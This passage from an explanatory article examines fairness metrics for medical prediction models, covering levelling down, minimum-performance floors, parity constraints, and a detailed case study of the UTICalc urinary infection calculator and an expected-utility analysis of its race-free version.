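Newer models still have large gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model that learns from images and text together. On the Boston data, the model's rate of false "no finding" results differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

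In *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026) audited small classifiers, some of which ran on a simulated quantum computer. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images. The condition was present in 28.5 per cent of images from patients aged 40 or under and 45.6 per cent of images from patients over 60. Even a perfect model would therefore have a demographic parity gap of 17.1 percentage points and a ratio of 0.63 between the two groups' positive prediction rates. For this reason, Franco and colleagues treat the parity gap as a description of the predictions, "not as a quantity to be minimised". The smallest gap among their CheXpert models was 16.0 points.

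To detect levelling down, they also set a rule that a fairness method was acceptable only if it narrowed the gap in AUC between groups and lowered the overall AUC by no more than 0.02. Of 24 models trained with fairness methods, 17 had a smaller gap than the original, and 14 of those also met the limit on AUC. The model with the smallest gap, 0.011 on a set of skin images, failed because its overall AUC had fallen from 0.737 to 0.695.

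The rule is sensible, but this study was too small to apply it reliably. AUCs typically varied between repeated runs by about 0.03 on the X-rays and 0.05 on the skin images, both more than the loss the rule permits. Franco and colleagues note that the rule uses overall AUC, so a model could pass while becoming worse for one group. They did not calculate each group's AUC after applying the fairness methods.

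*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) reports eight evaluations of a Fairlearn tool that sets a separate threshold for each group without changing the trained model. The evaluations cover a wider range of data: criminal justice, income, law school, consumer lending, agricultural lending, a benchmark collection, health care and education, although two used the same law school data.

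With demographic parity as the target, the tool narrowed 9 of the 14 gaps that started above 20 percentage points. Four of the five failures disappeared when Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, and the fifth disappeared when he chose the thresholds on data the model had not been trained on. The tool widened three of the four gaps that started below 5 points, by only 0.1 to 2.2 points. These increases are weak evidence of harm, but they suggest there is little to gain from constraining a model that is already close to parity.

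The clearest warning came from a consumer lending model that predicted default 2.78 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest, although the poorest defaulted only 1.44 times as often. The tool brought the ratio to 0.97 by raising the predicted default rate from under 4 per cent to about 40 per cent in every income group, when only 20 per cent of borrowers defaulted. The tool was also choosing thresholds for a different measure of accuracy, which may account for much of the increase. Either way, poorer borrowers became far more likely to be labelled a bad risk, even though the new ratio looks like a success for them.

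The only health data came from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which the models used to predict high use of care. The gaps for two of the three models fell from 7 and 9 points to about 1 point. The third model's gap grew from 9 points to 25, but choosing its thresholds on new data reduced it to 4. All three models lost 7 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

### The case against strict equality

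Mittelstadt and colleagues accept gap metrics for detecting disparities but object to using them to choose a model. They argue that in medicine, accuracy matters to patients in its own right. A missed cancer is no less harmful because the model misses as many in another group. Levelling down adds missed cancers in one group without preventing any in the other, so it needs some other justification.

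One possible justification, which few philosophers accept without qualification, is that equality is good in itself, whatever it does to people's welfare. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite an example from Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen, in which a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard. Someone who cared only about equal welfare would let all three drown.

The other possible justification is that equality has good effects, such as less stigma or conflict, that outweigh the harm. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this in principle but argue that developers rarely measure such effects. They also think levelling down is more likely to damage solidarity between groups than to build it. That is plausible for a cancer test, since patients who learned that a hospital had deliberately made their test worse would have reason to resent the hospital.

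### Minimum floors and worst-group improvement

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" with minimum rate constraints. Instead of requiring equal sensitivities, a hospital would set a floor c and require:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) ≥ c, for every group g

A minimum sensitivity of 0.85 for each group separates the invented models in the table more usefully than the gap did. The original model fails, as do the two that only made patients worse off, while the model with sensitivities of 0.96 and 0.88 passes.

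Another option is to choose the model whose worst-off group does best. Zhang and colleagues call this minimax fairness. If e(g) is a model's error in group g, the rule selects the model with the smallest value of:

max over g of e(g)

Under this rule, making group A worse improves a model's ranking only if it also helps the worst-off group. The rule can still lead to a large loss in one group for a small gain in another. It ranks a model with a sensitivity of 0.81 in both groups above one with 0.95 in A and 0.80 in B, although the first model detects 14 fewer of every hundred ill patients in A and only one more of every hundred in B. Zhang and colleagues also recommend choosing a model only if no alternative improves one group without harming another, but both of these models could meet that condition.

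Neither approach works if it uses only sensitivity, because a model that flags every patient would satisfy both. A hospital would also need to set a minimum specificity, or it could apply the rule to net benefit instead. Some groups are also harder to diagnose, such as older patients, who often have several conditions. A minimum that is easy to meet for 30-year-olds may therefore be impossible to meet for 85-year-olds. The hospital would then have to lower the minimum, find a better model or stop using the model for those patients.

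### The defence of parity constraints

A parity requirement can force developers to investigate a gap they would otherwise have ignored, and some gaps are fixable. In the October 2026 audit, the small classifiers trained without fairness methods had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.65 for patients aged 40 or under, and 0.79 to 0.85 for older patients. EVA-X, a large chest X-ray model included for comparison, had an AUC of 0.945 for the youngest group and at least 0.907 for the others. The gap was therefore mostly due to the small classifiers, not the difficulty of the task, and the remedy was a better model. A developer who closed the gap with a penalty would have met the requirement without discovering this.

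Levelling down is easier to defend when care is scarce, because a patient's chance of getting an appointment then also depends on who else the model flags. Suppose 100 people in each group are ill, the model flags 90 in A and 80 in B, and the hospital has 150 urgent appointments. Ignoring false alarms, if the hospital fills them at random from the 170 flagged patients, about 79 go to A and 71 to B. If the developers lower both sensitivities to 0.78, the model flags 78 in each group and each gets 75 appointments. Group B is better off because about four more of its patients are treated, and the hospital still treats 150 ill patients in total.

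This falls outside the objection of Mittelstadt and colleagues, which concerns losses that help nobody. But the hospital could get the same result with the original model by giving 75 appointments to flagged patients from each group, although doing so by race would raise the legal problems described earlier. If it later found 20 more appointments, it could fill all of them with ill patients flagged by the original model, but only six with ill patients flagged by the levelled-down model.

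## A urinary infection calculator whose predictions became fairer while outcomes did not

An ill patient usually wants an urgent appointment, but some predictions lead to a painful procedure that helps only a few of the people who undergo it. About 7 per cent of feverish children under two who come to an emergency department have a urinary tract infection. Children this young can't produce urine on request, so getting a sample quickly requires a catheter. Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department* that a catheter causes discomfort and can introduce an infection, while a missed infection can lead to sepsis or scar the kidneys.

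UTICalc, a calculator developed at the University of Pittsburgh, helps doctors make this decision for children from the age of two months. It works in two steps:

1. A clinical model estimates the risk of infection from what the doctor already knows. At 2 per cent or more, it recommends a catheter sample.
2. A second model adds the results of the urine test. At 5 per cent or more, it recommends antibiotics.

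The clinical model in version 1, from 2018, used the child's age, sex and circumcision status, how high the fever was, whether the fever had another likely source, and whether the child was Black. It identified about 95 per cent of infected children and spared about 35 per cent of uninfected children a catheter.

The developers included race because doctors record fewer of these infections in Black children. *Reassessment of the Role of Race in Calculating the Risk* (2022) pooled 11 studies and found that the odds of infection were 2.44 times as high in non-Black children as in Black children, and 4.84 times as high in the studies with the least risk of bias. In a model that applies an odds ratio of 2.44, entering "Black" lowers a child's estimated risk from 4 per cent to 1.7 per cent. MDedge describes a case in which the calculator recommended testing a White child but not a Black child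 with the same symptoms.

There is only weak evidence that undertesting produces such a difference in the records. *Racial differences in urine testing of febrile young children* found that doctors tested Black children less often than White children, and that 2.4 per cent of the Black children tested had an infection, compared with 3.3 per cent of the White children tested. If doctors had waited for stronger signs before testing Black children, we would expect the tested Black children to have the higher infection rate. Black children also didn't have more missed diagnoses or unscheduled return visits.

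Even if infection rates really differ by race, that wouldn't show that race causes the difference. *Disparities in Urine Testing Among Febrile Children in US Emergency Departments* objects that using race this way implies a physiological difference for which there is no evidence. Version 2, in 2020, kept the model but alerted doctors when race had determined the result. Version 3, in 2022, replaced race with two other predictors, a fever of at least 48 hours and a previous urinary infection. Its overall accuracy was about the same. A summary by Smith quotes the developers as expecting the change to bring "an 18% increase in testing of Black children" without finding more infections.

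### Who gained and who lost a recommendation

In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) compared versions 1 and 3 on 292 children with complete data, 112 of them Black. They chose equal opportunity as their measure of fair predictions because a screening tool is meant to find infected children of any race. They also used expected utility to estimate the consequences for patients.

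| | Version 1 | Version 3 | Change | Reported P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.4383 | 0.1414 | −0.2969 | below 0.0001 |
| Children recommended a catheter | 58.6% | 56.2% | −2.4 points | 0.65 |
| Expected utility | 0.9504 | 0.9499 | −0.0005 | 0.54 |
| Gap in expected utility, other children minus Black children | −0.0151 | −0.0068 | +0.0083 | 0.44 |

The first row shows a large improvement in equal opportunity, but Anderson and colleagues report only the gap, not each group's true positive rate. Because a true positive rate can't exceed 1, the group with the lower rate averaged at most 0.56 under version 1. That group was presumably Black children, whose estimates the race variable lowered. The gap may have narrowed because version 3 detected more infections in Black children, fewer in other children, or both.

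The overall share of children recommended a catheter barely moved, but this hides two large shifts in opposite directions:

| Recommendation under version 3 | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter newly recommended | 27 (24%) | 8 (4%) |
| Catheter no longer recommended | 7 (6%) | 35 (19%) |
| Unchanged | 78 (70%) | 137 (76%) |
| Net change | +20 (+18 points) | −27 (−15 points) |

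A prediction ratio would have detected these shifts. Anderson and colleagues don't give each group's starting rate, but the counts imply that the ratio of Black children's catheter rate to other children's rose by at least 75 per cent. The ratio doesn't measure how many of the newly recommended catheters would reveal an infection.

Three of the same researchers, Anderson, Shaikh and Visweswaran, had earlier compared the two versions in *Measuring and Reducing Racial Bias in a Pediatric Urinary Tract Infection Model* (2024) and built three more models designed to be racially fair. They found that fairness could not improve on every metric at once, as the impossibility results on calibration and error rates would predict.

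### From predictions to expected utility

In decision analysis, a utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is. The expected utility of a decision is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

Expected utility = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its utility)

Anderson and colleagues drew a decision tree with two choices, whether to use a catheter and whether to give antibiotics. The tree then branches on whether the urine test is positive, whether the child has an infection and whether the infection resists the drug. They define expected-utility parity as equal expected utility across racial groups, and measure departures by subtracting Black children's average expected utility from that of other children.

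The utilities are calculated from prices. An emergency visit without a catheter costs $900 and a visit with one costs $1,300, plus $23.67 for the procedure. Antibiotics cost $4. A child whose infection persists returns for another $900 visit and $4 prescription. The researchers squared the difference between each bill and a constant, k, rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted them from 1. They set k at $1,117.50 so that using a catheter and not using one would have equal expected utility in the tree at a 2 per cent risk of infection, the threshold UTICalc uses.

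The utilities in this table are calculated from those prices:

| What happens to the child | Bill | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No catheter, no infection | $900 | 1.00 |
| No catheter, infection missed | $1,804 | 0.64 |
| Catheter, no antibiotics, no infection | $1,324 | 1.00 |
| Catheter, no antibiotics, infection missed | $2,228 | 0.01 |
| Catheter and antibiotics, no infection or infection cured | $1,328 | 1.00 |
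| Catheter and antibiotics, infection resists the drug | $2,232 | 0.00 |

Neither average expected utility nor its racial gap changed significantly between the two versions. Anderson and colleagues conclude that removing race made the predictions fairer without making outcomes fairer. Their general argument is sound, because equal predictions can still lead to unequal decisions, and equal decisions to unequal outcomes.

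A change in recommendations might also barely affect average utility if the people affected are close to the treatment threshold, where benefits and harms nearly cancel out. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, compared risk estimates with and without race for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Leaving out race made the estimates much less accurate for some groups, yet using it raised net benefit by at most 17 per 10,000 people in any group. At least 95 per cent of people got the same recommendation either way, and the rest were mostly close to the threshold.

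Only the second of these reasons can apply to UTICalc, because the new version changed the recommendation for 26 per cent of children. Many of those children may have had risks close to 2 per cent. Coots and colleagues add that the gains from using race can be much larger when treatment is scarce, because the cut-off then depends on capacity and may be far from the point of indifference.

### Whether outcomes really stayed the same

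A non-significant result does not show that two things are equal. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. To support a claim of no meaningful difference, researchers need something like an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is too small to matter. They must therefore decide how large a difference would matter.

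Using the utilities above, a treated infection has an average utility of about 0.90, because one in ten resists the drug, and an infection missed because the child wasn't tested has a utility of 0.64. Expected utility changed by −0.0005, with a standard deviation of 0.0013, so a fall of 0.003 is within the usual margin of error. A fall that large would equal about 12 more missed infections per 1,000 children, of whom about 70 are infected, and few doctors would call that negligible.

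The reported P-values are also hard to reconcile with the paper's standard deviations. The racial gap in utility changed by 0.0083, with a standard deviation of 0.0027. A change about three standard deviations from zero would normally give a P-value near 0.002, but the paper reports 0.44. The change in equal opportunity is only two standard deviations from zero, which would normally give a P-value of about 0.05, but the paper reports one below 0.0001. Each test used 1,000 random resamples, too few to establish a P-value that small. If the standard deviations are right, the evidence for a change is stronger for the utility gap than for equal opportunity, the reverse of the paper's conclusion.

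The improvement in equal opportunity may also depend on very few children. If 7 per cent of the 292 children were infected, and Black children had lower odds of infection in line with the pooled odds ratio, only about four of the infected children were Black. Changed predictions for one or two of them could then shift the gap by 0.30.

A more basic problem is that nobody measured these children's outcomes. The tree calculates expected utility from each version's own risk estimates. Version 1 gave Black children lower estimates, so their calculated number of infections was lower and their expected utility higher. This helps explain why the utility gap favours Black children, although version 1 probably missed more of their infections. Removing race raises Black children's estimates relative to those of other children, which narrows the utility gap even if no child's care changes. When two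 versions give different risks for the same child, at least one is wrong, but the tree provides no way to determine which.

Expected-utility parity has the same weakness as demographic parity when illness is more common in one group. Suppose 3 per cent of Black children and 7 per cent of other children are infected, and doctors find and treat every infection. Expected utility is then 0.997 for Black children and 0.993 for the others, a gap that no improvement in diagnosis can remove. A calculator that missed about half of the Black children's infections would close it.

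### What the prices leave out

The utilities measure billed costs, which are a poor guide to what happens to a child. An uninfected child scores 1.00 with or without a catheter, because bills include the price of the procedure but not the discomfort. A missed infection counts as another visit and prescription, with no allowance for kidney scarring. A missed infection also scores 0.64 if the doctor never tested the child but 0.01 if the test missed it, although the child is equally ill in both cases.

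Before rounding, the value for an uninfected child is even slightly better with a catheter than without one, because a $900 bill is further from k than a $1,324 bill. With these values, the tree would recommend a catheter for every child. Since it didn't, the published figures are probably not exactly the ones the researchers used.

Anderson and colleagues also had to remove an option that doctors have in practice, giving antibiotics without testing. When it was in the tree, it had the highest expected utility under every utility function they tried. This is unsurprising when a course of antibiotics costs $4 and the utilities include no harm from side effects or from the spread of resistant bacteria. The assumed resistance rate of 10 per cent comes from a study of a different illness, an abdominal infection called spontaneous bacterial peritonitis.

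Researchers could improve the analysis by asking parents and doctors how they weigh a catheter against a missed infection. The method allows this, and it can also represent an aversion to rare disasters, which net benefit leaves out. The weakness is in the numbers that Anderson and colleagues put into the tree, and they acknowledge that utilities are hard to measure and that people may disagree about them.

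Doctors don't follow the tree either. Kinlin and colleagues tested version 3 on 2,561 feverish children in two Canadian emergency departments. Of these children, 111 had a urinary infection. The doctors made their own decisions. Doctors at one hospital didn't usually use UTICalc, and its use varied at the other.

| Who decides | Children tested | Infections missed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1,157 | 2 |
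| UTICalc, threshold of 2% | 1,719 | 4 |
| UTICalc, threshold of 5% | 731 | 20 |

The doctors seem to have used fewer tests and missed fewer infections than the calculator at 2 per cent. But the comparison is biased in their favour, because an infection in a child they didn't test counted only if the family later reported a diagnosis, and about a fifth of those families did not complete the follow-up. Kinlin and colleagues suggest that the calculator may be more useful to doctors with less experience of children. They report no results by race, so their study can't show whether version 3 treats Black children better than version 1 did.

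UTICalc's thresholds also changed in 2023. It now recommends a test only when the estimated risk is above 5 per cent, and a discussion between doctor and family when the risk is 2 to 5 per cent. Some of the 77 changed recommendations in the study by Anderson and colleagues would now be recommendations for a discussion, and whether those children were tested would depend on what doctors say and what parents prefer.

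### What a review of 63 metrics recommends

Interest in outcomes is still unusual. Of the 63 fairness metrics that Matos and colleagues reviewed, only 19 were designed for health care, and only one measured clinical utility. That metric, subgroup net benefit, is net benefit calculated separately for each group, as in the statin example.

They sorted the metrics into three levels of guidance. Their verdicts on the main ones are:

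| Metric | Verdict | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio and demographic parity | Use with caution | Only if flag rates matter, risk is equal across groups and the threshold is appropriate |
| Conditional demographic parity | Recommended | If the legitimate factor is not expected to interact with group |
| Difference in AUC | Recommended | Alongside a comparison of calibration |
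| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended | If there is a clear clinical rationale |
| Differences in calibration error | Use with caution | With a calibration plot for each group and a measure of ranking |
| True and false positive rates | Use with caution | Reported together, if both matter |
| Lowest true positive rate in any group | Use with caution | One small group can decide the result |
| Equalised odds | Inadvisable | Unclear how to combine the two error rates |
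| Difference in overall accuracy | Inadvisable | Treats both kinds of error alike |

UTICalc shows how hard it is to meet the conditions for the disparate impact ratio. It meets the first, because the rate of catheterisation matters in its own right. It probably fails the second, because recorded infection is less common in Black children. The third is doubtful because the developers have since changed the threshold, and Matos and colleagues warn that parity at one threshold doesn't guarantee parity at another.

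The reviewers based these verdicts on their reading of the literature and did not test the metrics on data. One of their examples seems too favourable to metrics that ignore outcomes. They suggest that such a metric might have revealed the bias in the care programme that used cost to measure need. Conditional demographic parity could have revealed it, but the simple prediction ratio made the score wrongly appear to favour Black patients.

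The review gives two examples in which leaving sensitive characteristics out of a model gave worse results. In a study of glaucoma surgery, the departure from demographic parity by sex was 0.134 for a model without sensitive characteristics and 0.038 for one that included them. In UK Biobank, a diabetes model that included ethnicity had a higher net benefit for Asian and Black people than one that left it out. Removing race narrowed the gap in true positive rates for UTICalc, but developers can't assume the same will happen with other models.

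Matos and colleagues also question whether a gap of any fixed size between groups should count as unfair. A gap between AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different consequences from one between 0.70 and 0.60. Like the critics of levelling down, they would set a minimum acceptable performance for every group. They want researchers to report intervals and to link fairness metrics to patients' outcomes.

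Subgroup net benefit could be calculated for UTICalc from laboratory-confirmed infections, without any prices. At a threshold of 2 per cent, 49 unnecessary catheters count as much as one infection found. The 20 additional catheters for Black children would be a net benefit if they found even one more infection, and a net loss otherwise. The 27 fewer catheters for other children would be a net benefit only if no infection was missed as a result. Anderson and colleagues don't report how many of these children were infected, and with so few cases, a single infection could reverse the result for either group.
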